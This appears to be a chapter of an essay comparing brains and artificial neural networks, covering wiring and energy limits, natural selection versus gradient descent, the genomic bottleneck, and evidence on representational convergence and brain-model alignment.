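Researchers can test the effect of wiring costs by adding them to an artificial network. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues did this in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023). They gave each of 100 units a position in a three-dimensional space. The network saw where a goal was, had to remember it, and then had to choose which of two steps would bring it closer. Training reduced the sum

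task error + γ · Σ |wᵢⱼ| · dᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The third factor, cᵢⱼ, measures how easily signals can travel between the two units by all available routes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Strong, long connections therefore incurred a large penalty. A second group of networks learned the same task with an ordinary penalty that depended only on the size of the weights.

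The spatial networks developed several features that neuroscientists find in brains. Their connections formed modules with short paths between them, and units that carried similar information tended to lie near one another. The comparison networks could also learn the task, even though these features were weaker or absent in them. For this task, then, the features came from the combination of learning and limits.

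The result is limited evidence that brains resemble one another partly because they share limits, since the task was simple and the researchers chose the penalty with brains in mind. It does not show that limits on wiring produced the same features in animals, or that harder tasks could also be done without them. But it identifies a possible cause that is absent from ordinary pretraining, where the error being reduced has no term for the distance between units.

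The need to limit wiring may also partly explain why single neurons are so complex. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) compared ordinary units with units that had several branches, using the same number of weights for both. A layer with D inputs and D ordinary units has D² weights. If each unit has K branches, and each branch receives every input, a layer with D/√K inputs and D/√K units has the same number of weights, since K · (D/√K)² = D². For example, with four branches per unit, four units replace eight, and both layers have 64 weights.

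The researchers trained image-recognition networks of both kinds on a large collection of photographs. The branched networks performed about as well as the ordinary ones as long as they had at least a quarter as many units. The same was true after the team removed 85% of the weights. Experiments with transformers and speech recognition led to similar conclusions. The branches did not noticeably increase what a network could learn, but they reduced the number of separate outputs it had to send from one layer to the next.

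The study also estimated the wiring needed to deliver signals to their targets. In a simplified model of a chip, the wiring needed fell roughly with the square root of the number of branches. For brains, the estimate covered only the length of the wires and left out the resources used to collect signals within each neuron. The study gives a reason why branched neurons might save a brain energy and space, but it doesn't show that they evolved for that reason.

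### Similar limits in computers

Computers also use much of their energy to move information. On a chip, the energy needed to send a signal rises in proportion to the length of the wire, as *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* explains. *Neuromorphic engineering* estimates that loading one byte from off-chip memory takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a ratio of about 64,000 between the energy for fetching two 32-bit numbers and the energy for adding them. The ratio varies with the hardware and the size of the numbers.

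If computers and brains face the same limits, engineers might arrive at brain-like designs without copying brains. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that brains are highly efficient and that advanced AI will therefore be much more like a human mind than people would otherwise expect. He predicts that such AI will use computing power and data in brain-like ways and need something like an upbringing.

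This inference holds only if the limits on brains and networks are close enough in size, and the ways around them similar enough, for the same design to be best for both. The table compares some of these limits. The numbers come from sources already cited in this section, except for the 100 megawatts, which is a round figure for a large training run.

| Limit | Human brain | Computers | Difference |
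|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 megawatts | Computers use 5 million times as much |
| Cost of moving information | 35 times the cost of computation | 1,000 to 64,000 times the cost of an addition | Unclear, because the definitions differ |
| Speed of the basic elements | At most about a thousand spikes a second | Billions of steps a second | Computers are about a million times as fast |
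| Memory next to the computation | 59 to 590 terabytes in synapses | At most 288 gigabytes in any of 170 AI processors surveyed | The brain has 200 to 2,000 times as much |

The estimate for the brain's memory assumes that each of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses stores 4.7 bits. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. A processor usually has to fetch weights from memory, and a large model needs many processors with links between them. Engineers reduce the cost by handling requests from many users together, a method called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

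E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b,

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the additional energy for each request. With one request, the whole of k falls on that user. With a hundred, each user's share is k/100. Very large batches save little more energy and make every user wait longer. A person cannot hold a hundred conversations at once, so a brain has no use for this method.

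Many current language models also use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of the weights for each token. Werbos and Wack compare this with the way primates limit their long-range connections. The design seems closer to sparse firing, because most of the network is inactive but the active parts may be far apart. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that the experts sometimes run on different machines, which requires resource-intensive long-distance communication.

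Differences in speed can also lead brains and computers to different designs. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* imagines a method of processing images that needs far fewer operations but takes a thousand sequential steps. Evolution would probably not have found it, because neurons are too slow, but a computer could use it easily. Similar limits make some resemblances likely, such as sparse activity and reduced data traffic. They are a much weaker reason to expect the same combination of abilities as in animals, and no reason to expect animal-like motives.

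The energy that one kind of machine uses does not set a minimum for others. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, from 2023, compared a 12-watt brain with the 21-megawatt supercomputer Frontier and concluded that superintelligence was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. But the brain itself shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, so the objection applies only to particular ways of building AI.

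### Thirty years and ninety days

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216,000 megawatt-hours, about 41,000 times as much. Engineers can evidently train a network with more energy than any animal could supply to its brain. But the brain's total includes everything the brain does in those 30 years, while the network's covers only training, so the ratio does not show that brains are 41,000 times as efficient at learning.

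The brain's total leaves out the rest of the body, which the brain needs in order to learn. A whole person uses about 100 watts, which reduces the ratio to about 8,200. Smaller models also take much less energy to train. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes about as much energy as a whole human body uses in 25 years.

The brain's total also leaves out evolution. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes evolution as a kind of pretraining that leaves animals with innate abilities such as detecting threats. The training run in this example equals the 30-year energy use of about 41,000 human brains. A single line of ancestors with a new generation every 30 years would include that many brains in about 1.2 million years, and natural selection needs whole populations. Not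 all of that energy should count as learning, since evolution also produced livers and immune systems, and the genome can pass on only a small amount of information. The network's total also omits the energy used in earlier experiments and by the people who wrote the training text.

Developers can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn separately. If 100 million people use the model, each user's share of the training energy is about 2.2 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in four and a half days. Each answer then takes additional energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that human speech takes about 6 joules a word, by dividing the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. The 12 language models in the comparison used less than that per word, but only because they processed many requests together. The models' figures are also per word produced, so a model that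 writes a long chain of reasoning before a short answer could use far more energy for each word the user reads.

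## Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection produced the brains of crows and octopuses, and gradient descent sets the weights of language models. Both repeat a simple cycle many times and can produce a working system that nobody understands. Some writers treat training as a fast version of evolution, while others compare it with what an animal learns during its life. These comparisons lead to different conclusions about AI, and judging them requires looking closely at what happens in a single cycle.

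### One cycle of each

Suppose the deer in a population differ in leg length, partly because they carry different genes. Deer with longer legs escape wolves more often and leave more fawns, so the genes for long legs become slightly more common in the next generation. Each fawn also has a new mixture of its parents' genes and a few new mutations, which arise regardless of whether they would be useful.

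In pretraining, the network predicts every token in a batch of text. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the errors, layer by layer, to find the derivatives that gradient descent needs for its usual step,

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the average error and η the step size. If a weight is 0.5, its derivative ∂L/∂w is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The positive derivative means that a larger weight would increase the error, so the weight goes down.

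| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, across many individuals | Usually nothing, since there is one set of weights |
| What counts | The number of surviving offspring | The error on each token |
| What changes | How common each gene variant is | Every weight, by an amount calculated for it |
| What carries over | Genes, but in most species little of what individuals learned | All the weights |

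### Selection can also climb a gradient

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes the averages of several traits at once, such as leg length and body weight, when many genes affect each trait:

Δz̄ = G · ∂ ln W̄ / ∂z̄

Here z̄ is the list of trait averages, Δz̄ is their change over one generation, and W̄ is the population's mean fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring. The last term is a gradient, which measures how steeply fitness rises as each average increases. G is a table of inherited variation, listing how much each trait varies genetically and how much the traits vary together.

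Lande's equation has the same form as the weight update, except that G replaces η and the sign differs because selection raises fitness while training lowers error. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 0.5, their covariance is 0.4, and the gradient is 0.2 for the first trait and −0.1 for the second. The first trait changes by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the second by 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03. The second trait increases even though selection favours a lower value, because the same genes also affect the first.

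Ordinary gradient descent would have moved each number in the direction of its own slope. But *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) explains that some training methods also replace the single step size with a matrix, so using a matrix does not distinguish evolution from training. A more important difference is that G depends on genetic variation in the population. If all the deer had the same genes for leg length, G would be zero for that trait and selection could not change leg length, however useful longer legs might be. Training needs no variation among copies of a network, because backpropagation finds the slope from a single copy.

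Training follows a gradient, and so can the average of a large evolving population, although no individual mutation does.

### Blind variation and calculated steps

Calculating the slope saves a lot of trial and error. Backpropagation finds the derivatives for all the weights with a few times the computation needed for one prediction. Estimating them by changing one weight at a time would take about a trillion predictions in a network with a trillion weights. Random changes do little better. In a network with n weights, typically only about 1/√n of the length of a random step lies along the steepest direction, or about a millionth with a trillion weights, and half of all such steps point in a direction that increases the error.

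García Fernández and colleagues describe many methods that search without derivatives. These methods generally need more evaluations and progress more slowly with many parameters to adjust, although recent versions have been competitive with backpropagation in neural network models. Evolution compensated for its inefficiency by acting on many variants at once, in vast populations, over hundreds of millions of years.

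Backpropagation works only if the error changes smoothly as each weight changes, and it adjusts only the weights of a layout that someone has already chosen. Natural selection can act on any inherited difference that affects reproduction, including a new type of cell or an extra layer of tissue. In AI, people make most of the comparable changes to a network's layout.

The two processes also receive very different feedback. A deer's whole life contributes one number to natural selection, its count of surviving offspring, and that number mixes the effects of its legs, immune system, brain and luck. If a clever deer dies of an infection before breeding, its offspring count doesn't reflect how good its brain was. A network that trains on ten trillion tokens gets a separate error for each one, and the training algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to those errors.

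Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection in that a long attempt at a task may receive only one score. But the algorithm still calculates how each weight affected the probability of what the model did, so it doesn't change the weights at random.

These differences support the view that AI is feasible. Chalmers argued that designers with foresight ought to be faster than evolution, and backpropagation provides a limited kind of foresight about which small changes will help. But a faster search does not show that a given network architecture can reach human-level intelligence, because there may be no setting of its weights that would produce it.

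### Bits per generation

Biologists have tried to measure how much information selection can add to a genome. In a model that the physicist David MacKay published in 1999, a genome is a string of G binary digits, each with one correct value, and fitness is the number of correct digits. Every generation, the fitter half of the offspring survive.

Without sex, the population gains at most about 1 bit of information per generation. Keeping one half of a group and discarding the other supplies one bit, like the answer to a yes-or-no question. Useful mutations in different individuals cannot combine, so their lineages compete.

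With sexual reproduction, the gain is on the order of √G bits. Each child receives a random mixture of its parents' digits, so the number of correct digits varies among children much as the number of heads varies in repeated coin tosses. For a genome of a million digits, half of them correct, the standard deviation is about 500. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average number of correct digits by a few hundred, and the survivors' children then inherit new mixtures of these gains.

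The result depends on every digit adding to fitness independently. In real organisms, a mutation that lengthens a beak may be useful only if other genes strengthen the jaw. An earlier calculation, from 1995, accounted for sexual reproduction and put the limit for any one part of an organism at a small fraction of a bit per generation.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, so fixing n letters of DNA counts as 2n bits. The average gain per generation can be no more than

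k · N · C,

where N is the population size and C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. The factor k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If the fitter half leaves all the offspring, C is 1 bit, so a sexual population of 1,000 could gain at most 2,000 bits per generation.

Strong selection usually achieves far less than this limit. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can accumulate up to N bits per unit of C, while very strong selection may accumulate only one bit. They think this is why earlier calculations, which ignored chance, gave much stricter limits.

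Simple arguments about the limits of natural selection can go wrong. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, repeats an argument that if two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection supplies at most 3 bits, since log₂(16/2) = 3. But an addendum reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction did not match the post's conclusions. In another version of the program, the amount of information a population could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenth of the mutation rate would allow a hundred times the information.

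The two limits give very different estimates of how much selection could have changed the human brain since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about seven million years ago. That is about 233,000 generations of 30 years. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added 29 kilobytes, about as much as a few thousand words of plain text. At √G bits per generation, it could have rewritten the entire genome in about 79,000 generations.

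If the lower figure is right, a short set of genetic changes was enough to turn an ape's brain into a human one. That would be mildly encouraging for engineers, but a short set of instructions can still be hard to find because there are so many possible sets to search.

### A genome and a file of weights

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds at most 2 bits, which makes the whole genome at most 775 megabytes. Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's open model from 2025, has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, about 1,300 times as much as the genome.

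Both figures are upper limits on useful information. Hledík and colleagues expect the genome to contain far less than its maximum, because much of the sequence is partly random. Networks also have spare capacity. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that engineers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with very little loss of accuracy.

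A genome is also a doubtful counterpart to a file of weights. Weights set the strengths of connections, as synapses do in a brain. By the lower estimate in the previous section, a human brain's synapses hold 59 terabytes, or 59 times the size of the model's file. The file is therefore much larger than its biological counterpart if that counterpart is the genome, but much smaller if it is the synapses.

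### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution can change synapses only by changing the genome, which has to guide the growth of a brain that contains far more information than the genome does. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome instead of clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because their brains are highly structured at birth.

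Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues estimate that a complete table of the possible connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* would take roughly 90,000 bits, or a small multiple of that if it included their strengths. The worm's genome could easily hold that table. They estimate that the wiring of the human cortex might take at least 10¹⁵ bits, while the human genome has on the order of 10⁹. Our genome therefore cannot list every connection and has to contain rules for making them, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

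Simple rules can produce repetitive wiring, but it is harder to see how they could produce a particular skill. Spiders can build webs soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact set of rules could specify a working network. Their small "genomic" network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it for every pair of units builds a much larger network. They then trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the improved weights, rebuilt the large network and repeated the cycle.

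For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genomic network had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the rebuilt network classified 94% of new images correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, it classified 79% correctly. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent at about 3,500-fold compression.

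The head start was mostly specific to the task. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. On a harder set of colour photographs, the rebuilt network began at 76% but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. These results do not support Zador's suggestion that innate structure speeds learning, although the team did find faster learning when it transferred only the early layers to a new set of images.

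The experiment shows that compact rules for these tasks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, and what the large network learned passed directly into its "genes", which does not happen in animals. Their compression was also much weaker than the factor of 100,000 to a million that they estimate for the human cortex.

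In an experiment that bears on whether artificial systems will develop animal-like capacities, researchers trained a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Networks that started with random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which earned nearly as much reward as running. Networks built from a genome compressed about fivefold ran normally. They also adapted faster than uncompressed networks when gravity was increased by 50%. The compression seems to have favoured simpler solutions that still worked when conditions changed.

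Every animal brain grew from a genome, which could be one cause of the similarities among animals. Ordinary training doesn't involve a genome, so if growing from one does cause those similarities, a network could match an animal's performance by quite different means. The evidence so far comes from one simulated body and a handful of training runs.

### Whether brains approximate gradient descent

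The brain also has to adjust its synapses during life, and neuroscientists disagree about how. García Fernández and colleagues consider it highly implausible that brains use backpropagation. Standard backpropagation sends errors backwards through exact copies of the connection strengths that carried the signals forwards. A synapse has no obvious access to that information. It can respond only to local conditions, such as the activity of the cells it connects and the level of neuromodulators.

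A brain could still move roughly down a gradient without calculating it. García Fernández and colleagues suggest that when a random fluctuation in neural activity leads to a better outcome, a signal that reaches large parts of the brain strengthens the synapses involved. Averaged over many attempts, this trial and error tends to go in the same direction as the gradient, but it is slow when a single signal has to guide a great many synapses.

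In *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025) propose a more efficient mechanism, in which a neuron receives an ordinary input at one moment and a feedback signal at another. Each synapse changes in proportion to the product of the two signals and also weakens gradually. They prove that if the feedback connections settle into a stable state, the synaptic changes follow the gradient multiplied by a local factor. If that factor has the same sign across the circuit, the circuit learns by something close to gradient descent, without needing exact copies of any weights.

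In simulations, circuits with randomly chosen connections came to follow the gradient in this way. The rule could also train networks of units whose output changes in abrupt steps, where ordinary gradient descent trained only the last layer. Ziyin and colleagues also report that simple evolutionary dynamics, which never calculate a gradient, quickly produced gradient learning. If so, evolution may have produced a version of the method that engineers use.

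Some anatomical evidence supports the idea that synapses in a living brain change in the direction of an error gradient. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum receive sensory signals through one set of fibres and learning or error signals through another. But the theory rests on mathematics and simulation, and anatomy alone cannot show that synapses change this way. Features that brains and artificial networks share, such as edge detectors, are also weak evidence, because they may come from the images and not from the learning rule.

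Whether AI is feasible does not depend on the answer, because gradient descent already trains capable networks. The answer matters more for deciding whether training is like the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

### What training corresponds to

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training a language model is a kind of evolution. They compare each gradient step to a small mutation, the training text to an environment, and prediction error to selection pressure. They are responding to researchers who say that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar, because the models acquire grammar without one. If training is evolution, they reply, its success is no evidence of how children acquire language, and the models may even have evolved something like a universal grammar themselves.

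The comparison does not fit their own definition of evolution as blind variation and selection in populations over generations. Gradient steps are not blind, and training normally involves one network rather than a population. They also call the network's architecture a "digital genome", but training leaves the architecture unchanged, whereas evolution works by changing the genome. The quantity of training text better supports their conclusion about children. They cite an estimate from ChatGPT that a person would need about 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

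In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope instead compares training to learning within a lifetime. He is responding to the idea that AI abilities could suddenly outpace efforts to keep AI safe, much as human abilities leapt ahead in a very short stretch of evolutionary time. Pope attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, everything a brain has learned is lost at death. Once human culture could preserve even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as it had through evolution.

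Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve, because they already use most of their computing power for training and relatively little for searching for designs. He therefore thinks the human leap is no evidence that AI will make a similar one. He accepts that progress could become very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but says those possibilities need separate evidence.

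His argument is strong against a direct analogy with evolution, but part of the bottleneck he describes may still exist, because most of what a deployed copy of a model works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it or uses it for training.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander (2026) compares AI companies, which choose learning algorithms, to evolution, and pretraining to predictive learning in the brain. According to one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts the next sensory input and corrects its errors. From these comparisons he argues that it is a mistake to dismiss a language model as "just a next-token predictor". Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Similarly, training a network on prediction does not determine what its internal calculations are like.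 Researchers at Anthropic found, for instance, that one of the company's models predicts line breaks by rotating curved shapes in a six-dimensional space.

The second half of this argument depends only on the distinction between a training target and the mechanism that training produces, so it would hold even if the predictive brain theory were wrong. It does not show that the mechanisms in brains and networks are alike.

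No single comparison works for every question. Pretrained weights resemble a genome because every copy of a model starts out with them, but they also resemble synapses because particular experiences changed them directly. The answer to a question about sudden progress depends on how much evolution and training each keep from one round to the next, and Pope is right that they differ in this.

Comparisons of how efficiently networks and animals learn have to include what the animal inherits. A language model reads far more text than any child hears, but the child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The genome can pass on at most 775 megabytes per generation, a limit called the genomic bottleneck, while ten trillion tokens of text take up tens of terabytes. What the child inherits therefore can't be a large store of facts, and probably consists mostly of a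 good brain layout, good learning rules and some innate behaviour. To give a network the same advantage, engineers would have to find better layouts and learning rules, and more text would not be a substitute.

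## Language models trained on human text

Language models often resemble people, but this is weak evidence that intelligence tends to take a human-like form. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, so many human traits would appear in it even if no other intelligent system had them. Problem-solving in crows is better evidence because crows did not learn it by imitating people. Evidence of convergence in artificial networks has to come from resemblances that copying doesn't explain, or from networks that learned less from people.

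### What the next-token loss rewards

Over a text of T tokens, the average error that pretraining reduces, called the next-token loss, is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the bar means "given the tokens before it". The loss depends on what the writer wrote next, not on whether it was true.

Suppose that 80% of writers on a travel forum name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 20% wrongly name Sydney. A network that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93 on that word, using natural logarithms. A network that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50, although it makes the mistake far more often. The average loss is always lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so pretraining pushes a network towards making the same errors as people, as often as people make them. A good predictor also learns that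 this mistake is less common in encyclopaedias than on forums. Later training can favour correct answers, but it often relies on people's preferences, which are another human influence.

A trait can also pass from text into a network without anyone describing it. People see orange as more like red than like blue. They also write about red and orange in similar contexts, such as sunsets and autumn leaves, while blue more often goes with sea and sky. Because similar words follow "red" and "orange", the network predicts better if it treats them alike, and gradient descent moves its internal numbers for the two words closer together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reproduced a 2021 finding that the distances between colours in such networks closely match the distances people perceive. The networks had learned only from text, so they picked up the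 pattern from people who could see. (Whether they know what the words mean is a separate question.)

Copying is only one possible explanation. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement of colours by counting which colours appear near each other in photographs, which suggests that both arrangements partly reflect the world. But cameras record three colour channels chosen to suit human eyes. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, give the example of bees, which see ultraviolet but not red. Pictures made for bees might lead a network to a different arrangement.

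### How much a resemblance is worth

Some invented numbers show how much copying weakens the evidence. Suppose we want to know whether general constraints on intelligence produce some trait, such as a habit of checking one's own work. If they do, we expect the trait in an intelligent system with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.3. Finding it in an independent lineage then has a likelihood ratio of

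0.9 / 0.3 = 3,

so it makes the first hypothesis three times as likely relative to the second. Someone who began at 50% should move to 75%.

People write a great deal about checking their work, so a language model would probably show the habit anyway. If copying alone predicts it with probability 0.85, the ratio is

0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06,

and the same person should move only from 50% to about 51%. Letting copying and general constraints each produce the trait separately hardly helps. The probabilities become 0.985 and 0.895, and the ratio about 1.10.

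The absence of the trait would also be less informative. It would make the first hypothesis seven times less likely relative to the second in an independent lineage (0.1 against 0.7), but only one and a half times less likely in the language model (0.1 against 0.15). Examining a hundred language models would not help much, because they learn from much the same web pages and their effective sample size is close to one.

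In biological terms, a resemblance that comes through text is closer to homology than to convergence. Removing every example of the trait from the training text and retraining the model would be the equivalent of disabling a shared gene such as *Pax-6*. If the retrained model still checked its work, the ratio would rise back towards 3. But removing every example would be hard, because a trait can leave traces in text that never mentions it, as the colour example shows.

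### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Huh and colleagues offer an explanation other than copying for why capable networks grow alike. They argue that text and images are both records of the same world, so as networks trained on either improve, they will come to represent that world in the same way. The idea is named after Plato, who thought that a single reality lies behind what we perceive.

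A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two networks' lists cannot be compared number by number, but researchers can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each item they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of k neighbours for item i, the score over n items is

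(1/n) · Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

A score of 1 means the networks share every neighbour, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to each other.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence between networks: few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like AI, which could make networks converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

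Several teams questioned these measurements in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity without being more alike. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Some measures also rise when the lists of numbers get longer. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

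After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items correlated much less strongly with the language model's capability. For one common measure, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the overall measures also differ from the neighbour measure because they compare exact distances or similarities. They linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This measure covers the whole collection without comparing distances, and it still generally rose with model size after correction.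 Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the trend for both neighbours and trees. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

A more serious problem is that, in a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision network might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption naming the same make. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so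 the larger collection had not made agreement impossible.

Agreement between text and images held up when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The networks therefore share broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say they would expect from overlapping internet data. The researchers also found that recent language models no longer follow the earlier trend when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests.

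Language models may resemble one another partly because they start out alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributes this to their shared transformer design. *Anolis* lizards likewise evolved similar forms from nearly the same starting point.

There are mathematical reasons to expect some convergence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes proofs that networks that solve certain training problems optimally have matching representations, provided the data were generated in a suitable way. It is harder to know whether real text and photographs meet that condition, or how close real training gets to the optimal solution.

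The evidence so far suggests that a network trained on captions and one trained on photographs will probably both represent dogs as more similar to cats than to bridges. This is partly because captions and photographs reflect the same world, but also because people produce both and tend to photograph and write about the same things. A network could also share such broad categories with an animal and still be far from having the animal's combination of abilities.

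### Matches with brain recordings

Researchers compare networks with brains by giving both the same pictures or sentences. They fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activity, then test it on new material. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is often called a brain score.

An influential study compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), people took its results as evidence that the brain, like a language model, may work by predicting the next word. The paper warns against this inference because the brain activity a model predicts need not reflect the core of how people process language. A model can predict brain activity well by tracking simple features, such as when words occur and how common they are.

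*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used much stricter tests. A model's activity had to predict the recordings better than controls such as random numbers or the same activity shifted in time, and pass three further tests. None of the 146 comparisons between models and brains passed. The tests could detect some real similarity, since one part of them succeeded when Jia compared repeated recordings in one dataset. But the same part failed to find a reliable match between different people in another dataset, so some of the failures may be due more to the data than to the models. The study is a single-author preprint that reanalyses existing data.

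Other studies find matches that are harder to dismiss. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predict brain activity across several languages and many brain regions, and that how predictable each word is to a model does not explain which of its layers predict best. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers matched the timing of brain activity more closely in larger models and in models given more preceding text. The predictability of the words did not fully explain the match.

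Even a real match between a language model and a brain would be weak evidence of convergence. The model learned from sentences that people produced, so copying could explain the match as well as a general constraint could. Vision is a better test because photographs are a less direct product of human thought.

A brain score means little without knowing how well one brain predicts another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this brain-to-brain prediction as the standard. Existing networks reach about 90% of that standard for a region of macaque visual cortex that responds to objects, but fall far below it for a part of the frontal cortex. The resemblance is therefore closer in the region that does roughly what the networks were trained to do.

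Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, think shared images and tasks are not enough to explain such matches. Brains and networks both have to make predictions with limited resources. A shortcut such as "cows stand on grass" saves resources until cows appear on beaches, and each exception then takes extra resources to handle. Regularities that hold in many settings take fewer resources in the long run, so both kinds of system should end up with them. The argument is mostly theoretical, but researchers could test it by keeping the images and the architecture the same, varying how much conditions change during training, and checking whether the match with brains improves by more than the network's accuracy would predict.

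Bosch and colleagues expect brains and networks to match only where their circumstances overlap, including their senses, goals and resources. They point out that the remaining differences are systematic. Many vision networks, for example, recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Inferring that a trait in one animal lineage also exists in another requires much the same overlap in circumstances.

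### Systems that learn less from people

No artificial network is entirely free of human influence, but some learn much less from people than language models do.

| System | What its training rewards | Human influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi | Winning games against itself | The rules of the games, the network's layout and the search method |
| Networks trained only on images | Treating different views of a picture as alike | People chose what to photograph and how to frame it |
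| Networks trained only on video | Predicting hidden parts of a scene | People chose what to film |
| Language models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Correct final answers | Pretraining on human text, and problems that people wrote |

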